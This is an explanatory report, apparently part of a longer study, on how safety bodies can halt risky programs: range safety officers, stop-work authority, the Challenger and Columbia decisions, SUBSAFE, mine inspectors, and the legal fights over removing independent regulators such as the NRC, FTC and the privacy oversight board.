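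That same month, the Air Force ended a test of an unarmed Minuteman missile over the Pacific after a fault. In March 2025 the German company Isar Aerospace lost control of its first Spectrum rocket soon after liftoff from Norway. The termination system shut off the engines about 30 seconds into the flight, and the rocket fell into the sea close to the pad. New rockets often fail, so their builders have to plan for the likely termination of the first few flights.

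### The launch that went ahead without permission

A destruct system is useful only after liftoff. Before then, the main safety control on a commercial launch from a private site is the licence. SpaceX violated its licence on 9 December 2020, when it launched SN8, an early prototype of Starship's upper stage, from its Texas site. The FAA had refused the company's request to waive the limit on public risk.

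The FAA was worried about a blast wave. In some weather, layers of air can focus the pressure from an explosion on distant towns, where it may break windows and injure people. A termination system cannot remove this danger, because destroying a fuelled rocket near the ground may cause a large explosion. The Verge reported in June 2021 that an FAA inspector had warned SpaceX's staff over an open phone line, minutes before liftoff, that a launch would violate the licence. SpaceX launched anyway. SN8 climbed about 12 kilometres and exploded during its landing attempt, but no one was injured.

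The FAA suspended any testing at the site that could affect public safety. It made SpaceX investigate the breach and review its safety culture, then approved the company's corrective actions. The next prototype flew on 2 February 2021, eight weeks after SN8. The FAA announced no fine, but from March it required an FAA inspector on site for every Starship test flight.

Eight weeks was a mild penalty for ignoring a refusal, particularly since SpaceX needed some of that time to prepare its next rocket anyway. On a Space Force range, the safety staff could have stopped the countdown themselves, and the manual also lets an FAA representative call a hold on a licensed launch. In Texas, SpaceX's own staff controlled the countdown, so the FAA had the legal power to stop SN8 but no physical means of doing so.

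### Why launch programs accept this veto

Rocket companies rarely dispute that somebody should be able to destroy their rockets, though they complain about the cost of range safety. One reason is that engineers can calculate where a rocket would land and roughly how many people it might hurt, and both the company and the range can check the answer. The risk from a corroding reactor head or a dangerous AI model is much harder to reduce to one number.

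The two sides also agree on the destruct criteria before launch, when nobody knows whether this rocket will fail. An engineer who wants a looser destruct line therefore has to argue for it in general terms, before there is a failing rocket to save.

That agreement involves some bargaining. The National Research Council found in 2000 that the ranges were in effect writing a separate version of the safety rules for each new launch system. A radar beacon could cost $60,000 on one rocket and less than $20,000 on another, partly because some engineers negotiated better than others. The limit on expected casualties has also changed, from 30 per million launches in 2000 to 100 now, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the newer one adds all hazards together.

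The officer does not have to answer for the mission's success. A flight control officer who follows the rules has little to explain, even if the rocket was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas a reactor regulator who closes a plant may face months of complaints about the cost. The officer's superiors are less insulated from pressure to launch. They want to launch more often, and the Florida commander recalled that the base used to be "the range of the 'No'". Under the manual, safety chiefs must enforce the rules but also avoid "undue or overly restrictive requirements". The National Research Council wanted safety managers to be able to take unresolved concerns to senior commanders "without putting their jobs on the line", which suggests that formal independence may not be enough.

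The officer needs no help from the launch crew to destroy the rocket, because the destruct system is already on board. The range will not normally allow a launch without one. An approved system may still work badly the first time anyone uses it on a new vehicle, as happened on the 2023 Starship flight.

Probably the most important reason is that little is usually left to lose by the time the officer orders the stop. Under the stopping rule explained earlier, the less a needless stop would lose, the smaller the probability of disaster needed to justify one. A rocket that has veered far off course has already failed, so destroying it wastes almost nothing, and even a small chance of hitting a town justifies the command. Closing Davis-Besse early, by contrast, would have been expensive. The Apollo dispute also fits this explanation. NASA accepted explosives on the rocket's lower stages with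 little resistance but fought over putting them on the spacecraft, where an accidental explosion could have killed a healthy crew.

### What range safety does not cover

Range safety protects people who are not part of the mission. It does little for the mission itself, and crews depend on separate escape systems. It also cannot deal with every launch hazard. No destruct command could have stopped Starship's engines from breaking up the concrete under the pad at liftoff in April 2023 and throwing pieces far across the surrounding land.

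Destroying a rocket also breaks it into many pieces of debris, each a smaller hazard. After the Starship breakup of January 2025, air traffic controllers held aircraft away from falling debris over the Caribbean, and several crews asked to divert because they were running low on fuel. The FAA has since decided to tolerate more of this danger as launches become more frequent. *FAA will accept more risk to aircraft from space debris under new policy* (Head, 2026) reports that the agency has dropped a rolling limit meant to reduce the risk to aircraft.

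Commercial operators do not always need a termination system. The FAA's rules offer three ways to protect against an accident with several casualties. An operator can use "flight abort", the agency's term for ending a flight to protect the public. Otherwise, it must show either that any reasonably foreseeable failure would cause few casualties on average or that the vehicle has proven reliable.

In November 2026 the FAA proposed changes to these rules, with comments open until 9 December, according to Jspace News' *FAA proposes three changes to commercial launch safety rules* (2026). One proposal would let operators switch flight abort off for a single phase of flight and back on for a later one, but only if an abort in that phase would no longer materially reduce the risk and no key safety events remained in it. This is reasonable in principle, since an abort at the wrong moment can itself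 drop debris on people. However, operators would need to prove before launch that the system comes back on reliably.

Another proposal concerns where operators set abort limits. When a rocket leaves its planned path, the average number of casualties must be no more than 0.01. Some applicants have calculated this average separately for flights that the system aborts and for flights that stray beyond the limits of a useful mission. The FAA wants a single average for each type of failure in each significant period of flight. Suppose the system aborts 99% of off-course flights, with an average of 0.001 casualties, and the other 1% cause an average of 0.5. The combined average is about 0.006, which passes, although the average for the second group is 50 times the limit. The combined average is a fair measure of total risk, but it depends heavily on the operator's estimate of how reliable its abort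 system is.

The US Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Supercharges American Dominance in Commercial Space* says the proposals would cut regulatory burdens without compromising safety standards, and announces a larger overhaul for 2027.

On the Space Force ranges, Range Safety's responsibility for an outgoing space launch ends once the vehicle reaches a sustainable orbit or escapes Earth's gravity. A used rocket stage may later fall back uncontrolled, and flight abort does not apply to that fall. Operators must address this danger before launch, usually by calculating the likely casualties. The FAA's remaining proposal would let them show instead that the stage will break up enough that no single event would be expected to cause several casualties.

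## Stop-work authority for employees, engineers and inspectors

A range safety officer works outside the launch crew and can end a flight without its help. The people who first notice a danger are often the program's own employees or contractors. Stop-work rules let some of them stop the work, but someone else usually decides when it restarts.

### Any worker may stop a task

The US Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement issued its offshore drilling rule in April 2013, three years after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico. The rule, *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), introduced both stop-work authority and ultimate work authority, the power to decide when work resumes.

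When a worker calls a stop, the person in charge of the job must halt it in an orderly way, since stopping abruptly can also be dangerous. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the person with ultimate work authority must record any decision to resume in writing. The rule does not require that person to consult the worker who objected or anyone outside the company. If a drilling rig and a platform are working together, one person must hold this authority over both. Companies must explain the procedure to new workers and review it at every safety meeting.

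The Department of Energy's worker safety rule, published in the eCFR, covers contractors' employees at the department's sites, including the weapons plants. Employees may decline a task if they reasonably believe that it could kill or seriously injure them and that there is no time to use the normal reporting procedure. Their right to stop work is broader because it also covers dangers to other employees and "other serious hazards" as well as imminent ones. But they must use it in a "justifiable and responsible manner" and follow the site's procedure.

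That procedure must also specify who may restart the job, because the Department's list of workers' rights does not. The contractor writes the procedure, including the terms for resuming its own work after an employee stops it, as part of a safety program that a Department field manager reviews. If the manager neither approves nor rejects the program within 90 days, it takes effect anyway.

Companies can tolerate stop-work rights because most stops cause little disruption. If a crane operator halts a lift over a frayed cable, a supervisor can check the cable and resume within the hour. Stopping work is much harder when the danger takes two hours and 14 charts to explain.

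### The night before Challenger

On the afternoon of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol in Utah learned that a very cold night was forecast for Florida, where the space shuttle Challenger was due to launch the next morning. Thiokol made the shuttle's two booster rockets, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the boosters' segments. The engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal a joint quickly after ignition. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack.

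On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol engineers argued against launching in a teleconference with NASA managers, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

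The evidence that cold made the O-rings leak was mixed. Hot gas had leaked past O-rings on the coldest previous flight, in January 1985, and left thick black soot. But gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify the danger, he could not. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's recommendation but would not launch over its objection.

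For a few minutes, Thiokol had a veto in practice and only needed to repeat its advice. Its managers instead asked for a short private discussion, which lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. About ten engineers took part, and Boisjoly recalled none speaking in favour of launching. The senior executive, Jerald Mason, then told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers, including Lund, made the final decision. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol told NASA that the data were inconclusive and that it now recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke.

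Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing its crew of seven. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their position at NASA's urging, against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer.

Lund told the Commission that Thiokol had always had to convince NASA that its boosters were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved it. Five of the seals had held, so a "proof" that all of them would fail would have been wrong. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff shifted the burden of proof in the same way almost 16 years later, when they asked whether anyone expected an accident at Davis-Besse.

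The launch director, the shuttle program's manager and the head of space flight could have stopped the countdown, but all three testified that nobody had told them of Thiokol's objection. Mulloy had spoken to the program's manager by telephone that night, but only about weather at sea and ice on the launch pad. Mulloy thought the O-rings were a matter for his own level of management, and that Thiokol had settled it. The launch director testified that NASA would not have launched below 53°F if it had known of the objection. He had the benefit of hindsight, but NASA had postponed the same launch the day before because of crosswinds, so it was willing to stop when it had a clear limit to apply.

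On the morning of the Challenger launch, a team checking for ice measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster, where a joint would soon fail. The team did not report the reading because no launch rule covered surface temperatures.

In July 1985, after an O-ring had eroded on a previous flight, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the boosters that might have stopped the launch earlier. Under the constraint, a shuttle could fly only if someone resolved or waived the problem. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row, and the officials above him did not know. As the booster project's manager, he was responsible for delivering the boosters and could also excuse them from a safety restriction.

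### Engineers who own the requirements

A technical authority takes away the project manager's power to waive safety requirements. Engineers outside the program's chain of command set those requirements, and the manager has to ask them for every exception. The engineers can refuse without proving that a design is dangerous, because the requirement stands unless they agree to waive it.

The US Navy has run its submarine safety program, SUBSAFE, on this principle for decades. The program began after USS Thresher sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but the Navy thinks a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room. Thresher had about 3,000 joints of that type. During its last overhaul, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on the understanding that the tests would not delay the ship. Fourteen percent were substandard, which suggests more than 400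 bad joints on the whole submarine, according to *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* (2003). The submarine went back to sea despite these results.

SUBSAFE divides the work among three offices. The technical authority controls the requirements and approves any departure from them. The program manager builds or repairs the submarine and is responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the requirements. A separate safety office audits the work. When a submarine is ready, the program manager presents the evidence to a senior official with the other two offices present, and any of the three can halt certification until its concern is resolved. This happens once before sea trials and again before the submarine may operate without restrictions. The Navy will not certify a job whose records are missing, however good the work was.

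Three offices that must all agree will block more safe submarines than one office would. The Navy limits this problem by restricting SUBSAFE to whether a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding. Other programs cover fire, weapons and the reactor.

The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. Since then it has lost only USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard and had not been certified under SUBSAFE. Sullivan testified that the program would not have prevented the loss, while NAVSEA, the command that runs SUBSAFE, says the cause is unknown.

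This comparison overstates SUBSAFE's effect, because submarines were already getting safer. Only three of the 16 losses came after the Second World War, or about one every six years. At that lower rate, the Navy would still have expected to lose six or seven submarines in the 40 years after Thresher. Better designs and training, rather than SUBSAFE, probably prevented some of those losses. The count also leaves out dangers beyond the program's scope, such as the 2012 shipyard fire that damaged USS Miami so badly that the Navy scrapped it.

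The structure also did not keep people careful by itself. In the mid-1980s, Navy reviewers found that past success had made staff complacent and that they had started to treat standards as goals. The Navy had created the separate safety office in 1985, partly to prevent this, and the loss of Challenger a few months later made the reviews more urgent.

### What NASA built after Columbia

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found NASA's outside advisory panel ineffective and held up SUBSAFE as a model. Its *Report Volume I* (2003) describes briefings in which NASA said that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but the board found that this was not true in practice. During Columbia's last flight, a team of engineers asked for pictures of the shuttle to see what damage a piece of foam had done. Managers refused, so the engineers had to prove that the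 crew was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it.

Waivers had also become routine. The shuttle had 4,222 components in the most critical categories, and 3,233 of them, or 77%, were flying under a waiver. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without a NASA review.

The Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and have the sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Each of these powers addressed a particular failure. Mulloy, for instance, had waived his own project's launch constraint. His project had also never classed O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so it had not filed the reports that would have alerted senior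 managers.

A 2002 task force had proposed a simpler arrangement, in which an independent safety office would hold one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, alongside NASA and its main contractor. The Board thought this imperfect. An engineer who owns the requirements can object while the design is still on paper, but a key-holder who sees the evidence only at the end has to stop a finished vehicle, much as the Atomic Energy Commission would have had to stop a finished reactor at Fermi 1. Still, the Board agreed that an independent office should be able to halt launch preparations and to intervene after liftoff.

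The Board also praised the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that independently checks each Air Force launch and confirms in writing that the rocket is ready. Air Force rockets had failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. Some of that gap probably reflects differences in the rockets and in what each customer was willing to pay, rather than the checks.

NASA at first followed the recommendation closely. It gave named engineers, called technical warrant holders, authority over systems such as the orbiter and over whole engineering disciplines. They did not report to program managers, and their funding was separate. They had the same authority as a program manager on matters of human safety, and headquarters settled disputes. NASA also set up an Engineering and Safety Center to run its own tests and analyses, so that reviewers did not have to rely entirely on a program's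 data. A group that checked NASA's preparations for the next shuttle flight judged, in a report carried by SpaceRef, that the agency had met the intent of the Board's management recommendations.

In 2006, under a new Administrator, NASA began moving this authority from the warrant holders to its existing engineering departments. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describes this arrangement as another way to carry out the Board's recommendation. NASA now has three technical authorities, for engineering, safety and health. The Administrator delegates each one through a headquarters chief and the directors of NASA's centres to selected individuals, according to NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer*. The technical authorities approve waivers of the requirements they are responsible for, but the program manager remains responsible for the safety of the mission.

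The change has a drawback. Engineers who work on a project know its hardware better than outsiders do, but they are also more likely to share its assumptions and miss the same errors. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times without losing another crew, but this is weak evidence about either arrangement, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, NASA would have had about a two-in-three chance of the same result without changing anything.

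### Mine inspectors and workplace inspectors

Government inspectors do not depend on the program for their jobs, but US law gives them very different powers in different industries. Under the Federal Mine Safety and Health Act of 1977, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must order the operator to withdraw people from that part of the mine, except for a few, such as those needed to fix the problem. The order takes effect immediately, though the operator can challenge it before an independent commission. The inspector normally decides when the danger has passed and miners can return.

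The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most other private workplaces, cannot stop work without a court order. Under its founding law of 1970, an inspector who finds an imminent danger tells the workers and the employer, then recommends that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. A judge can issue one without hearing the employer first, but it then lasts five days at most. If the Secretary arbitrarily refuses to go to court, workers can sue to make the Secretary act. Congress considered letting the Labor Department close workplaces on its own authority but decided against it because members worried about officials shutting a business without a judge's approval.

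Because OSHA needs a court order, a factory can keep running while government lawyers prepare their case, whereas a mine stays closed while its operator contests the closure. The difference may be smaller in practice, since an employer who knows that OSHA is going to court has good reason to fix the problem first.

Even a mine inspector's power to stop work has limits. In the year before an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia in April 2010, inspectors issued dozens of orders withdrawing miners from parts of the mine, mostly for repeated serious violations rather than imminent danger. Each order ended once the company corrected the particular fault, so those areas could keep reopening without the mine becoming safe overall.

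### Why people do not use the power

Weeks before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the risk-management company Lloyd's Register interviewed at least 40 workers in a safety review for the rig's owner, Transocean. Only about half felt that they could report risky actions without reprisal, according to results The New York Times obtained in July 2010. The sample was small, and the question was about reporting problems. Stopping a drilling job takes more courage than reporting a problem, so the share of workers willing to do it was probably lower.

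Fear of reprisal is only part of the explanation. Boisjoly objected as forcefully as he could. He told the Commission that he stopped when it became clear that nobody was listening, and that he believed managers had the right to hear an engineer's view and then decide. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the teleconference. NASA managers told him that it was not his concern and that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity.

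At NASA before the Columbia accident, people seldom used the hazard reporting system, and managers sometimes disregarded safety "time outs", the agency's version of a stop-work call. Engineers e-mailed one another about the foam strike, but their messages never reached the managers running the flight. At mission meetings, people felt pressure to stay quiet unless the discussion was about their own specialty.

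In the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, if nobody offers a minority opinion, managers must examine the proposal critically themselves. By contrast, on the night before Challenger's launch, NASA's managers took silence on the telephone line as agreement, although two engineers who had just spent half an hour objecting were still in the room in Utah. The managers would have learned much more by asking each engineer by name.

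### What protection from retaliation changes

Legal protection reduces what workers can expect to lose by stopping work unnecessarily. Suppose a worker values avoiding a serious accident at $1 million and thinks a needless stop carries a 20% chance of losing a job worth $50,000. The expected cost of a needless stop is then $10,000, so by the stopping rule explained earlier, the worker should stop the task when the chance of an accident exceeds about 1%. If the law would restore the job in half of such cases, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. A supervisor who thanks the worker after a false alarm may lower it further at no cost.

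Legal protection against retaliation helps more when it takes effect quickly. Under OSHA's law, a worker who suffers retaliation for raising a safety problem has 30 days to complain and generally has to rely on the Labor Department to bring the case. A miner has 60 days, and unless the complaint is frivolous, the Labor Department must ask for the miner's temporary reinstatement, so the miner can be back at work while the case continues. The Department of Energy lists separate complaint channels for its own staff and for contractors' employees at sites that OSHA regulates, so an employee may first have to work out which law applies.

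Lost pay can also deter people from stopping work. In 1974 two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool plant in Ohio refused to step onto a wire screen about 20 feet above the factory floor. A colleague had fallen through it and died less than two weeks earlier. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put reprimands in their files. In *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980), the US Supreme Court upheld a rule that protects workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury, if there is no time to get help through normal channels. But the Court noted that the rule does not require employers to pay workers for the time they refuse to work. Under mining law, by contrast, when an inspector's order idles miners, the operator must pay them for the rest of the shift and up to four hours of the next one, even if the order later proves mistaken.

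For a senior engineer, the most likely punishment is a worse job. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the Presidential Commission about the teleconference. Members of Congress then threatened the company's future NASA contracts, and Thiokol put him in charge of redesigning the booster joints. Few engineers who object to a launch can expect that much help from Congress, and McDonald received it only after seven people had died.

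## Who can overrule or remove the body that says no

A safety body can lose a lawful veto without anyone breaking a rule. A higher official can overrule a refusal, fire the members who made it, leave their seats empty, cut their budget, withhold information from them, or send the activity to an authority more likely to approve it. Only overruling makes someone take responsibility for going ahead with the activity the body refused. The other five methods can have the same effect without anyone mentioning the activity.

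### Overriding one decision in the open

The main protection against careless overrides is a rule that a named official must make the decision, preferably with published reasons. This rule has worked fairly well. For example, the Secretary of Energy had to explain publicly why the Department rejected the tritium recommendation.

In the US government's procedure for launching nuclear material, the President's decision is a normal step for the riskiest missions. Spacecraft that travel far from the Sun often get their electricity from decaying plutonium, which an accident could scatter. In August 2019 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 20, which sorts federal launches into three tiers.

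| Tier | What puts a launch in it | Who authorizes it |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times the "A2" quantity, the most that international rules allow in a standard transport package | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | More material than that, a chance of at least one in a million that an accident exposes someone to 5 to 25 rem, or a reactor using low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, after a review board has examined the safety analysis |
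| III | A chance of at least one in a million that an accident exposes someone to more than 25 rem, or a reactor using more highly enriched fuel | The President, after the same review |

The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board, whose members come from several departments and agencies, looks for gaps in the sponsor's safety analysis but cannot block a launch. A Tier III launch requires the President's authorization, so the President cannot later blame a lower-ranking official for the decision.

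The tier depends partly on the sponsor's own estimate of the risk. If the sponsor puts the chance of a severe exposure at one in two million, the agency head can approve the launch, even if the true figure is one in 500,000 and the President should have decided. The review board may catch such an error, since it examines every launch that carries a large amount of material. The procedure is also easy to change, because a later President can replace the memorandum without asking Congress.

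### The dismissal of Christopher Hanson

On 13 June 2025, a White House personnel official emailed Christopher Hanson, one of the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), to say that his position was "terminated effective immediately", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). Hanson's term was due to run until 2029. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better "when leaders are rowing in the same direction". Neither she nor the email mentioned a licence or vote that the President objected to.

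Before Trump fired Hanson, no President had fired an NRC commissioner since the agency began work in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The law lets a President remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office, a limit known as for-cause protection. Hanson said Trump had given no cause.

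The NRC replied that it had worked with fewer than five members before and would do so again. Some critics wanted more reactors. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body, warned that firing commissioners without cause "creates regulatory uncertainty" and could delay the expansion of nuclear power. A company that spends years on an application needs to know that the licence will remain valid under the next President.

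An override settles only one case, but firing a commissioner changes the votes in every later case and shows the remaining members that they could be fired too. The public also cannot tell which later decisions would have been different if the commissioner had stayed.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Slaughter

The US Constitution sets out how the President appoints senior officials but does not mention removing them, except by impeachment. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before a President could fire a postmaster. The Court reasoned that Presidents cannot carry out the laws alone and must be able to remove the people who act for them.

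Nine years later, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, the Court made an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices business practices, without giving a cause the law recognized. The Court ruled against Roosevelt because it regarded the FTC's work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative" rather than executive. Congress later created many more commissions, including the NRC, whose members had similar protection.

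The Court then narrowed the exception. In 1988 it remarked that people would now consider the FTC's powers executive, at least to some degree. In 2010 and 2020 it refused to extend the exception to new kinds of agency. By 2020 it recognized only two kinds of protected official: members of expert boards without substantial executive power, and lower-ranking officers with limited duties and no say over policy.

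In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit the administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, held that officials under the President's "general administrative control" must be removable at will.

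The majority pointed out that the FTC writes rules with the force of law, enforces them in its own hearings, and sues people on behalf of the United States. The Court had classed each of these powers as executive in earlier cases.

### What the ruling leaves for a safety board

The NRC also writes binding rules and decides disputes in its own hearings, so its commissioners' protection against removal without cause is very unlikely to survive a challenge. Critics recognized this on the day of the ruling, according to *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies* (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026). *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will.

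Within two weeks of the decision, the President had used his new freedom to remove the members of the Election Assistance Commission (Turley, 2026, *Slaughter Leaves Zombie Commission*).

The ruling does not automatically take away an agency's other powers. The majority noted that, in earlier cases, the Court had struck down only the invalid protection against removal and left the rest of the law in place. A commission can therefore still refuse a licence, but the President can fire its members for refusing.

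Two possible exceptions remain for boards. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld for-cause protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. That exception rests on the "distinct historical tradition" of the country's first national banks, and a new safety board would have no comparable history.

The other possibility concerns bodies that only investigate and report. The *Slaughter* majority repeated an older distinction between executive powers and those "of an investigative and informative nature", which may just help Congress legislate. It did not decide whether Congress can protect people who hold only investigative and informative powers from removal. Judge Gregory Katsas of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had speculated in December 2025 that *Humphrey's Executor* might still cover agencies with "purely advisory functions",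 according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Wins Independent Agency Firing Fight at DC Circuit*.

If that is right, a safety board almost certainly cannot have both the power to halt a program and for-cause protection from removal. Only a board limited to giving advice can have that protection.

### The privacy board

Even an advisory board's protection depends on the wording of its statute. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews the government's counterterrorism work and advises the President and Congress on whether it respects people's rights. In January 2025 the White House asked two of its Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days. When they did not, it fired them, according to JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025). It also fired a third Democrat, who did not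 join the lawsuit that LeBlanc and Felten brought.

In May 2025 a district judge ordered the reinstatement of LeBlanc and Felten, two Democrats who had been fired from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. The law does not expressly limit the firing of board members, but the judge thought at-will removal conflicted with the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts, according to Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025).

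The appeals court suspended that order on 1 July while the case continued. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) found that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to restrict a President's removal power. Courts have occasionally inferred protection from removal from a statute's design, but only for officials who judge cases, which the board's members do not do. LeBlanc and Felten also argued that their removal would leave the board without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard the same argument about two other boards and still let the firings stand during the lawsuits.

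The ruling was preliminary. The full D.C. Circuit declined to reconsider it later that month, and the court then put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. The case was still open in mid-November 2026, when the Brennan Center's *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026) urged the judges to side with the board. By then LeBlanc and Felten had been out of office for most of two years, so a final victory would restore little of the oversight they were appointed to provide.

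### Protecting the person below the board

Congress may have more room to protect an official who works under a board, such as the head of Voice of America, the government's international broadcaster. In 2020 the head of its parent agency fired the chiefs of several broadcasting networks, and senators from both parties objected. Congress responded by requiring a majority of a separate seven-member board to approve any such firing.

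President Trump fired six of the seven board members after taking office in January 2025. That July the parent agency told Michael Abramowitz, the head of Voice of America, to accept a job in Greenville, North Carolina, or lose the post. He refused, and the agency tried to remove him without the board's approval.

On 10 November 2026 the D.C. Circuit blocked Abramowitz's removal. In *Abramowitz v. Lake*, Judge Pillard (2026) held that the law was constitutional because the President can control the board's members and they can control Abramowitz, which keeps the chain of command intact. The law professor Jonathan Adler objected in Reason's *Does the President's Removal Power Extend to the Voice of America?* (2026) that this control is only formal, because a board with one member cannot vote to remove anyone.

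Adler expects the administration to appeal, and the Supreme Court may rule differently. Another appeals court has agreed to decide whether the President can fire immigration judges, who are also lower-ranking officers, at will. If the Voice of America ruling stands, the official who signs a halt order could be harder to fire than the board members who outrank that official. Removing all the board members would then protect the official, because nobody would be left to approve the dismissal.

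### Empty seats

A President can weaken a board without firing anyone by letting terms expire and not nominating replacements. The usual safeguards let members stay past their terms and let a board work with some seats vacant. These only delay the problem, and the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board lost its quorum despite having both. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board fell to one active member in January 2025, according to Just Security's *“Fired” Member of U.S. Privacy Oversight Board*.

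A program's supporters want the board's seats filled if the program needs a licence from the board to proceed, but they gain from empty seats if the board can only order stops, because the program continues unless the board acts.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum and supermajority rules in place of for-cause protection. A supermajority rule protects much better if it requires a fixed number of votes rather than a fraction of the members then serving. Suppose a five-member board has three members from the President's party and two from the other, and every licence needs four votes. If the President fires the two opponents, the remaining three still cannot issue a licence. If the law instead requires four-fifths of the members then serving, those three can issue any licence they all support.

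Such a rule would be harmful if the board also needed four votes to order a stop, because firing two members would then make a stop impossible, and even a full board would need support from both parties. The Service also warns that a supermajority rule could leave an agency slow or unable to act.

### Money and staff

A regulator with all its seats filled still needs money for inspectors, lawyers and travel. The clearest recent test of whether a President can disable an agency by leaving it without money involves the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which regulates consumer finance rather than safety. The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, an arrangement meant to shield it from yearly budget fights in Congress.

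The Trump administration argued that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) could not ask for more money because the Federal Reserve lacked the "combined earnings" mentioned in the law. A district judge rejected this argument, and Russell Vought, who was running the bureau, requested $145 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Mixed Messages on CFPB Set for Grilling by Full DC Court*.

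The administration also wanted to cut the bureau's staff. In February 2026, the 11 D.C. Circuit judges hearing the case considered whether such cuts can disable an agency that Congress has not abolished, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Hears En Banc Argument* (2026). In June, the court declined to immediately approve a plan to lay off about half of the remaining staff and sent the plan to a district judge for review, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court*.

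Courts have slowed these cuts, partly because the law gives the bureau its own funding and requires it to do specific work. A safety body that depends on yearly appropriations has a weaker defence, since Congress can lawfully cut its budget.

### Information

A statutory right of access is the main safeguard against a program that hides problems from its overseer. This right has worked poorly when the government owns the program. In 2026, for example, the Energy Department refused requests from the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board.

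In *Slaughter*, the majority placed the "discretionary power to seek judicial relief" at the core of executive authority. Suing the program for the documents might therefore carry a new risk for a board, because it could weaken any argument that the board only investigates and informs and that its members can thus be protected from dismissal.

### Sending the work to a friendlier authority

A program can avoid a regulator's veto if another authority is allowed to approve the same activity. US nuclear law allows the Energy Department to approve the safety of its own reactors and weapons plants, which it runs through contractors. This practice is known as self-regulation. The contractor writes a safety analysis that identifies possible accidents and the controls against them. Department officials review and approve it, and the plant then operates within its limits. This resembles licensing,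 except that the officials who approve the work answer to the same Secretary as those who want it done.

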